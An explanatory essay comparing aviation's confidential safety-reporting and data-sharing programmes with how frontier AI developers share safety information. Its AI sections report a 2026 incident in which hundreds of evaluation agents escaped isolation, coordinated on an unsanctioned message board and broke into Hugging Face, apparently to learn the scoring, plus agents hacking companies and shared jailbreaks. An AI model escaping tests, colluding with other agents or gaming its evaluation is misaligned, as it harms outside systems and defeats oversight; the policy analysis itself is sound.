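# The airline practice of not competing on safety as a model for information sharing between AI developers

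## How do rival airlines pool their safety data, and has it made flying safer?

Airlines in the United States compete on fares, routes and schedules, but they pool much of what they know about safety risks. Pilots report their own mistakes, airlines share recordings from routine flights, and a non-profit organisation removes the names and looks for patterns that no single company could see. Airlines also rarely tell customers that they are safer than a rival. People usually summarise this by saying that airlines do not compete on safety, and some writers and policymakers want the companies that build the most capable AI models to do the same.

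"Not competing on safety" can mean three things. It can mean that airlines share safety knowledge, so that a company that discovers a hazard tells the others. It can mean that they don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Or it can mean that they don't cut safety to gain an advantage, for example by skimping on maintenance to offer lower fares. An airline could do either of the first two without the other, for example by sharing all its data while still advertising its safety record. None of these is an agreement to fly less or to hold back a product. Of the three, sharing has the most elaborate institutions, which date back to a crash in 1974.

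### Reporting to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot writing for Econlib, identifies the other airline as United.

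The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a near miss, meaning an event that caused no serious harm but could have. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party was chosen because it could guarantee anonymity, which would bring in more reports.

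Each form carries a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that might identify the people or companies involved, and the reports then go into a public database. NASA does not let these analysts also work for the FAA or an airline.

Filing an ASRS report gives a pilot only limited immunity. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement actions, except for reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with the names included. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the pilot. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years.

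NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and it has collected over 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received fewer, 8,846, and airline and air taxi pilots sent a little over half of them. The reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. NASA warns that the several thousand reports it gets each year of aircraft straying from their altitude might cover more than half of all such events or only a small fraction.

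### Who holds the airlines' data

Airlines also run a reporting channel called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees' reports go to a committee of management, union and FAA representatives, which accepts reports of honest mistakes and rejects those involving gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsehood. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and a regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, shields it from public disclosure. People in aviation call this non-punitive reporting. But AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* recounts that the Transportation Department's inspector general once called ASAP a "missed opportunity", partly because the FAA had no central database of the reports and had not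 made clear which incidents the programme excluded.

In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines search recorder data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as a steep bank or an unstable approach to a runway. This doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem, but a pilot's ASAP report may explain why the aircraft did what the recorder shows.

Since October 2007 both kinds of data have gone into the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). By ASIAS's own account, seven airlines signed up at the start. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, signs the agreement with each member, holds the airlines' data, de-identifies them and gives members the combined results. Jeff Mittelman of MITRE told Rosenkrans (2015), in *Peripheral Vision*, that because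 the FAA does not possess the records, they cannot be obtained from the FAA under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets Americans demand government records. He added that members may not use the data for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes. An FAA official told Rosenkrans that the agency cannot see any one operator's data.

Both law and contracts protect the data. An executive board drawn from government and industry decides which studies to authorise, according to ASIAS, and even accident investigators have to ask it for access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request data only about specific US airline accidents and may not publish what it gets without the board's approval.

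Airlines were slow to start pooling safety data. Aviation Week's *Air Transport Association headquarters* reports that only seven carriers came to a January 22 meeting at their trade association about exchanging safety data, because the others believed they would have to exchange data at that first meeting. The item gives no year, so it shows that airlines were nervous but not how long this lasted. By November 2011, 40 airlines were contributing, and an FAA official told Rosenkrans (*No Turning Back*, 2011) that all parties had much more confidence in the confidentiality than before.

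A reader of Murphy's article asked why a self-interested airline does not take everyone else's lessons and keep its own to itself. Part of the answer is that many operators fly too little to understand their own risks from their own data, as NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, points out. Members also get results early and take part in the studies. Still, the penalty for staying out is mild. In 2011, airlines that had not joined could use industry meetings and published safety measures to get most of what ASIAS produced. It probably matters more that the pool is mostly a record of things going wrong, which an airline loses little by contributing once nobody can trace it back.

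### From a terrain warning to a changed cockpit

Patterns found in safety data prevent accidents only if someone changes an aircraft, a procedure or a training course in response. Government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to make such changes. Two crashes had killed 340 people in 1996, and a White House commission had called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within a decade. CAST's presentation *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2018) lists airline associations, Boeing, Airbus, the pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA and NASA among its members.

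CAST ranks types of accident by how much they add to the risk of death, and works on the measures expected to reduce that risk the most. AeroSafety World (2007) explains that each member sends senior officials with the authority to commit their organisation, so the other members can expect it to act on decisions. Once CAST adopts a measure, which it calls a safety enhancement, manufacturers commit to the design changes, and airlines commit to upgrading aircraft and retraining crews. The measures are voluntary, but airlines are under some pressure to adopt them. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may monitor an airline more closely if it has not.

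The first ASIAS study looked at the alarm that sounds when an airliner seems to be heading for the ground. Some of these alarms go off when there is no real danger, and crews can learn to distrust them. An airline that sees a handful of alarms on the approach to one airport cannot easily tell whether its own crews are flying badly or the procedure takes every aircraft too close to a hill. Analysts can find out by comparing records from several airlines. They can also combine the flight data with terrain maps, weather data, radar tracks and the lowest altitudes to which controllers may direct aircraft.

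ASIAS finished its study of terrain warnings in 2008. Based on that study, CAST adopted three safety enhancements in 2009, its first from ASIAS data against "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground (as happened to TWA 514). ASIAS kept monitoring routine flights for this risk afterwards. In 2010 it added benchmarks, which let an airline compare its own performance with an anonymous industry norm. An airline that got twice as many terrain warnings as the norm, for example, would know to look at its own crews and equipment, without learning any rival's figure.

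The terrain-warning case is good evidence that cockpit data can lead to an industry-wide fix. It is weak evidence about lives saved, because ASIAS's history doesn't include counts of warnings before and after the three measures. The method did catch on. By 2019, CAST's 22 most recent measures had all drawn on voluntary programmes, according to *State-Industry Data Collection, Analysis and Information Sharing for Aviation Safety*, a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The older joint teams have since moved into a new US Aviation Safety Team, according to the reference page *CAST Safety Enhancements*.

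### What fell by 83%?

Sources disagree about CAST's best-known achievement. ASIAS says CAST reported in 2007 that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%, while the FAA says fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

A presentation published by ICAO defines both the fatal accident rate and fatality risk. The fatal accident rate counts accidents in which someone aboard dies. Fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people aboard who died, so an accident that kills everyone scores 1 and an accident that kills a quarter of them scores 0.25. The sum of these scores divided by the number of flights is the chance of dying on a flight picked at random. *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA, lists two accidents that show the difference. In November 2000, one person died during the evacuation of an Airbus A300 in Miami. A year later, another A300 crashed at Belle Harbor,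 New York, and killed everyone on board. Each counts as one fatal accident, but the Miami accident adds very little to fatality risk.

The 83% very likely refers to fatality risk, which the ICAO presentation labels as CAST's current metric and which is also the term the FAA uses. The baseline is less clear. CAST's original baseline covered accidents from 1987 through 1996, whereas ALPA measures from fiscal years 1994 to 1996, when there were 5.3 fatal accidents a year. In June 2000, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), an audit for Congress, found that the officials in charge still had not agreed on how to measure progress.

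The size of the drop is still believable. US airlines lost the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads from 1987 to 2000, or about 3.1 a year. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives a total of 13.9 for 2000 to 2022, or 0.6 a year. The annual rate fell by roughly 81%, though this doesn't adjust for the number of flights and both totals include the year 2000.

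Data pooling through ASIAS explains almost none of the 83% drop, because ASIAS opened in October 2007, when the decade was nearly over. ALPA estimated that the industry had hit its ten-year target within five years. ASRS alone cannot explain the drop, since it was already running throughout the baseline period. During that decade, CAST worked mainly from investigations of past accidents. The drop is therefore better evidence for rivals agreeing on fixes and carrying them out than for rivals pooling confidential data. NHTSA (2016), a document from the US road safety agency, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". These contributions would be hard to separate, because many CAST measures themselves called for new equipment.

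The years after 2007 are a fairer test of ASIAS, but by then fatal accidents were too rare to support firm conclusions. AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that US airlines had one fatal accident for every 16.3 million flight hours from 2001 onward. A single crash with no survivors equals about 20 months of risk at the 2000–2022 average. NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents its reports have prevented.

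Auditors have looked instead at how well ASIAS runs. The Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2013), found that it had grown from 11 original airlines (seven by ASIAS's own count) to 44, and captured voluntary safety data from 95% of airline operations. Congress ordered a second audit in 2018, and DOT OIG's findings were less favorable, according to a summary from the International Federation of Airworthiness. Coverage had reached 99%, but the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis and did not share national trends with its own safety inspectors. The FAA did not expect ASIAS to have full predictive capabilities until 2025.

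### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the Potomac River. The jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach path ran close to that route. The NTSB found years of warnings about helicopters and airliners near the airport, spread across several systems.

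| Source | What it showed near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports from pilots | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines (own reports), ASIAS |
| ASRS reports | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| FOQA flight recorders | 78 automatic orders to avoid a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines (own flights), ASIAS |
| ARIA, an FAA system that scores encounters by risk | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic arm, ASIAS |
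| PDARS, an FAA radar-based system | 348 passes within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic arm |

An earlier ASRS report described a similar event to the 2025 collision. A pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and had then appeared to turn into its path. In 2025 the helicopter's instructor pilot also told the controller that the jet was in sight. The radar counts call for more caution because they include passes in which a pilot had agreed to keep clear by eye, as was normal there. ASIAS's early and later estimates also conflicted, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

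Some of those who could have acted never saw the data. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. Most helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and when one found out, it changed its procedures. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the data took three to six months to appear and left out the radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other.

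The usual measure was also misleading. Airliners carry equipment that issues orders to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National, there were 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so the airport looked better than average. But the equipment does not issue these orders near the ground, and this collision happened at about 278 feet. Milder alerts still work at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them.

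The FAA has no such excuse, since its air traffic arm could see nearly everything. ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers were looking mainly for broken rules and classed none of them as a near midair collision. ASIAS could have used ARIA's distance measurements but was not monitoring them. Controllers at the tower had wanted Route 4 moved or removed since a near collision in 2013. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how the FAA repeatedly failed to act on their proposals. When they asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart instead, the FAA answered that such markings were for hazards on the ground. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and a few would talk to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

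The NTSB's summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. In Denver, ASIAS gave a joint FAA and industry team an analysis of collision risk, which led in 2022 to a new approach path that keeps arriving aircraft further apart, although the effort took a decade. The controllers' group in Washington, by contrast, was informal, and its members recalled hearing little back from higher levels.

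The NTSB also listed airline scheduling as a contributing factor because it regularly strained the control tower. Airlines can share their safety data faithfully and still crowd an airport enough to reduce its margin of safety. The board recommended a legal limit on flights in each half-hour to address this. It also asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters between aircraft and to tell operators promptly when they have been in one. The database and the alerts can both use radar positions, so neither would expose the pilots who file confidential reports.

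## What safety information do AI developers share, and what would an airline-style system add?

Proposals to apply the airline system to AI differ in which parts they would copy. James Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, wants to copy most of it. His *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a body modelled on CAST, where AI companies, regulators and academics would look for hazards together. Every AI product would have a report button that sent users' complaints to both the company and this body, which could also pool data from the AI systems themselves. Because the button would collect what users see, its reports would be closer to passengers' complaints than to pilots' reports. The button would not have captured the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began inside one of OpenAI's own tests.

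The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis focuses more on what happens after a failure, and argues for separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Aviation has versions of both. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of evidence in lawsuits for damages.

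*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, borrows less from aviation. It cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, and recommends requiring developers to report certain harms while letting users report voluntarily. Agencies could then pass anonymised findings to other companies. The report warns that people under-report even when the law requires reports, as happens with bad reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting may work better for risks that everyone wants to reduce, or when the law offers some protection to those who report.

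### What developers exchange now

The closest thing AI has to ASIAS is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Meserole told Congress that all six members had joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The agreement does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which Bommasani and colleagues list among the makers of frontier models. In May 2026 the Forum still described its plan to try sharing with other frontier developers as future work.

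According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get round a model's safeguards, and about threats from people trying to break in or tamper with a model. Members may also share evidence of dangerous capabilities, including models' ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and to act on their own. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. Most of it concerns what outsiders might do with or to a model. The agreement less clearly covers a model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests, although the Forum could treat this as evidence about autonomy.

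It is hard to tell how much the members share. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on risky prompts. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it has not published how many exchanges took place or an example of a safeguard that changed as a result.

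In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. A rival's tests can find problems that a company's own tests miss. But these results named the competitor, whereas an airline using ASIAS sees only an anonymous industry norm.

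Public databases reach more people but contain much less technical detail. Aviation's accident databases inspired the founders of the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in it as of March 2025. The entries come mainly from news reports, which seldom explain a failure well enough for another developer to avoid it. The editors have asked companies to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have a response. The database accepts cases of "near harm", but journalists rarely hear about failures that hurt nobody.

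Some reports are now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law mostly covers events that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, the EU rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry.

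Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for voluntary incident reporting in July 2026. By September, he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety testing before companies release new models, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). In November, California unveiled proposals that included independent monitors for AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

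Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its rivals Anthropic and Google. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, gave aviation as an example of companies helping one another with safety, according to a Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

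The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that these talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Amodei also called for slower development of the most advanced systems, which is a separate proposal because companies could agree on tests and share all the results without delaying any products.

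### How the parts compare

| Part of the airline system | Nearest AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential staff reports (ASRS, ASAP) | Whistleblower laws and companies' internal channels | No neutral outsider to whom staff can report their own mistakes |
| Routine operating data (FOQA) | Each developer's own logs | No known pooling of logs |
| Neutral holder of the data (MITRE) | Frontier Model Forum, in part | The companies it serves also support it |
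| Joint analysis (ASIAS) | The Forum's work on risky prompts; the 2025 cross-tests | No regular comparison of failures across companies |
| Agreed fixes (CAST) | The Forum's guidance; the planned standards body | No commitment by every member to carry out a fix |

Whistleblower laws are a poor substitute for ASRS because they protect people who report wrongdoing, while pilots who write to NASA are often reporting their own mistakes. An engineer who sets up a test environment badly, notices in time and fixes it hasn't seen any wrongdoing, but engineers at other companies may be about to make the same mistake. California requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, but an internal channel doesn't warn other companies.

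FOQA might be easier to copy. Developers could search their logs for agreed signs of trouble, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) trying to reach a computer outside its test. Companies would need to keep the right logs, and GovAI recommends that the law specify which data they must preserve.

AI developers probably fall furthest short of the airline system in agreeing on fixes, the part of that system with the best evidence behind it. A standards body run by three AI companies could agree on fixes, but without government oversight it would have no equivalent of the FAA inspectors who follow up on CAST's findings.

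### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of the agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Other developers can use findings like these to check whether agents in their own tests can reach one another or the internet, and to look for attempts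 to study the scoring.

*AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* says that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026). In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

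The companies seem to have learned about some of their own failures only because one failure became public. United, by contrast, at least knew about its own crew's near miss at Dulles in 1974. A shared search of developers' logs would probably have helped more than a confidential reporting system, because staff can't report incidents they haven't noticed. If one company had found agents leaving a test, a neutral analyst could have asked the others to search for the same pattern, and a body like CAST could have agreed on a better way to seal off tests.

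Once the break-in had happened, though, an airline-style system would have called for a public investigation. When an airliner crashes, the NTSB investigates whether or not the airline invites it, and publishes a report that names the airline. GovAI describes the investigations of the 2026 AI incidents as voluntary and limited, and says they left important questions unanswered. It recommends compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, with a follow-up to check that developers have made the changes they promised.

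An AI version of ASIAS might not have prevented the break-in. ASIAS data can take months to reach members, and an AI pool that slow could describe models that companies had already replaced. Warnings can also go unheeded, as they did near Reagan National.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Before companies can pool reports, they need to agree on what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It counts both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. Near misses are harder to define for AI than for aviation, which can use a measurable standard such as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other. If a model gives dangerous instructions to a tester who never meant to use them, people can reasonably disagree about whether harm nearly occurred.

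The Frontier Model Forum wants to define compulsory reports narrowly and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad rules would bury the important reports and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. GovAI wants compulsory reporting of near misses, including those that occur in training, testing and internal use. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as agencies learn. Aviation uses both voluntary and compulsory reporting, so it does not settle the argument. Pilots report most mistakes voluntarily, but operators must tell the NTSB at once about certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt.

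The Hugging Face case is a good argument for GovAI's position, at least for agents that escape a test. A rule could apply whenever an agent gains access to a system that its operators had not authorised it to use. That criterion is narrow enough to apply consistently, and it does not depend on anyone being injured. It would not cover every kind of AI failure, but CAST also started with only some kinds of accident.

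Airlines can also calculate incidents per flight, but AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a flight. If Mills's tens of thousands of incidents were exactly 20,000, the rate would be one in a thousand over 20 million test runs and one in ten over 200,000. Runs are also a poor unit, because one may last a few minutes and another a few days. In addition, a company that looks harder will find more incidents. Developers could still agree on a rate for one narrow setting, such as escapes per 1,000 hours of agent testing. They could also learn a good deal without any rate, as pilots do from ASRS reports.

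Hiding the source of a report is much harder with six companies than with 45 airlines. If one Forum member submits an anonymous report, each of the others knows it came from one of five companies. An unusual product feature or test design might reveal which one. Benchmarks also reveal information about the other members, because a company that knows the simple average for all six can use its own figure to calculate the exact average for the other five.

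A trusted third party could reduce this problem by circulating only the hazard and the recommended fix, or by waiting until two companies had reported something similar, though waiting would be risky if the hazard were urgent. Members could also accept that rivals will guess the source, and rely on a contract that limits what rivals may do with the information, as the Forum's agreement does. The small number of companies is less of a problem for individual staff, because an engineer at a large company could remain anonymous even if everyone knew which company the report came from.

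More members would make the source harder to guess but would also give more people access to sensitive findings. A working jailbreak helps an attacker, whereas a description of an unstable approach doesn't help anyone crash an aeroplane. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak for one model can often be reused on others. This is a strong reason to warn other developers and to withhold the details from the public until those developers have fixed the problem.

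*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes tiered access. Governments would receive everything, including commercially sensitive details of how companies train their models. Other developers and independent experts would see only information about risks, harms (including near misses) and protective measures. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. This rule is stricter than aviation's, since airlines outside ASIAS could get most of its lessons at industry meetings. Kolt and colleagues admit that the tiers overlap. For instance, a technique for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable. Companies may therefore have commercial reasons to hold back some of the most useful safety findings.

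Strict reciprocity also withholds warnings from developers who may need them. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting has to reach beyond frontier models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A group limited to frontier developers could miss such a threat, much as ASIAS could not warn the Army, which had never joined.

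Finally, a company that describes its failures may be giving evidence against itself. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents. Silence might not have protected OpenAI, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in. But if no outsider has noticed a near miss, a company's lawyer could easily advise it to say nothing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, and Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

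GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Aviation already offers such protection to companies as well as pilots. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that promptly reports its own violation and fixes it can avoid a fine. But ASRS excludes crimes and accidents, and filing a report doesn't stop crash victims from suing the airline. The airline example therefore supports protecting an engineer who admits a mistake, or a company that reports a near miss before anyone else finds it, but gives much less support to shielding a company whose AI agents have already broken into someone else's systems.

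## Why do airlines not advertise safety, and should AI companies stop doing so?

If companies can only share safety data when none of them sells itself as the safe choice, AI developers may have to stop advertising their safety before they can copy the airlines. Higgins links the two practices. He says CAST decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly, and he asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise itself as safer than another. But CAST dates only from 1997, and airlines had learned long before then not to mention safety in their advertising.

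### How airlines went quiet

*Commercial pacification*, by the historian Richard Popp, examines how American advertisers dealt with the fear of flying from the 1920s to the 1970s. Popp describes airlines that kept adding seats and had to fill them with people who were afraid to fly. Advertisers thought of this fear as feminine, or as a sign of an immature mind, and tried to soothe it. Gioino's Fortune article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (2026) reports that Popp found unwritten rules in force by the 1930s. Airlines did not show mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

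Airlines of that period still talked about safety. Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*, a blog post about airline marketing, cites advertisements from the 1930s and 1940s that boasted of safety records. This doesn't really contradict Popp, since boasting about a record and hiding the mountains are both ways to calm nervous customers. In 1942 the marketing professor John Frederick wrote that, according to surveys, fear kept more people from flying than cost did.

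By the 1960s, it was risky for an airline to be frank about the fear of flying. On April 28, 1967, Pacific Air Lines ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that acknowledged this fear. The comedian Stan Freberg had written it to make airline advertising more honest. Within days, the airline's vice president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs.

Gioino gives a later date for the end of safety advertising. In the 1980s, Pan Am ran a campaign to reassure passengers about hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told Fortune that the bombing led the whole industry to stop using the word "safe" for good.

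Airlines have sometimes advertised safety, or planned to. In 1991 Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, complained that airlines could compete on ham sandwiches and wine but that it was "not nice" to talk about maintenance. He said American had a commercial planned in case the FAA ever published safety figures for each airline. In the mid-1990s USAir advertised new safety measures after a string of crashes. Kiwi International, a discount airline, boasted of its "perfect safety record" after a terrible crash at its competitor ValuJet. A few years later, the FAA shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

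Crandall's complaint shows that the taboo existed six years before CAST, which is a problem for Higgins's account. Lockerbie may have strengthened the custom, and CAST may have turned it into a policy, but it began as a way to sell tickets. It is also older than data sharing, since Pacific's executives lost their jobs nine years before ASRS opened and 40 years before ASIAS. An AI company that stopped advertising safety would be copying a sales technique, and it might not share any more information as a result.

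It is harder to rule out that information sharing depends on airlines not advertising safety. Fly the Branded Skies suggests that airlines might be less forthcoming about accidents if safety set them apart. But the ASIAS ban on commercial use of shared data would still protect that data if an airline advertised its new aircraft or training.

Airlines do advertise safety, but indirectly. An advertisement with a grey-haired pilot, or one that mentions "experience" or "reliability", is partly about safety. The website AirlineRatings.com compares airlines on safety openly, and it put Air New Zealand 1.5 points ahead of Qantas in *Air New Zealand Named World's Safest Airline For 2024* (Thomas, 2024). According to *Top 25 Safest Airlines For 2024*, the editors looked at crashes, serious incidents, audits, fleet age and training, and Qantas lost first place because of the age of its fleet. Thomas,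 the site's editor, concedes that the margins among the top 25 are very small.

### What a crash costs the airline and its rivals

Not advertising safety makes commercial sense for airlines if a crash scares people away from flying in general and if passengers can't tell which airline is safer. Economists have studied whether each of these is true.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after US crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no effect before airline deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* (Savage) puts the loss at 10 to 15% of one month's traffic. According to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage), the upper figure came to about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline, but the airline's stock market value fell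 by an average of only $4.5 million, so investors evidently expected little lasting damage.

Savage also summarises Wong and Yeh's study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, which found a larger effect. An airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, or roughly half a month's traffic in all. Demand for other airlines temporarily fell by 5%.

A crash can affect a rival in two opposite ways, because some passengers switch to it and others stop flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate these effects. For each airline that had not crashed, they calculated the abnormal return, meaning the change in its share price beyond what the market as a whole would explain. They then fitted an equation of this form:

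abnormal return = a + b × (overlap with the crashed airline's markets)

If b is positive, investors expect direct competitors to pick up passengers. If a is negative, they expect even an airline with no overlap to lose business, because the crash has put people off flying. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both.

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that the share prices of an airline's rivals rose after it had a crash with few deaths and fell after a large disaster. Passenger numbers are less clear evidence of switching. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, a study of fares and traffic from 1984 to 1997, found that passengers did not switch between large airlines after one of them crashed, although small airlines lost passengers. Large airlines also did not seem to start price wars against a large rival that had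 crashed. On balance, an airline can gain a little from a rival's small accident but has good reason to fear a rival's large disaster.

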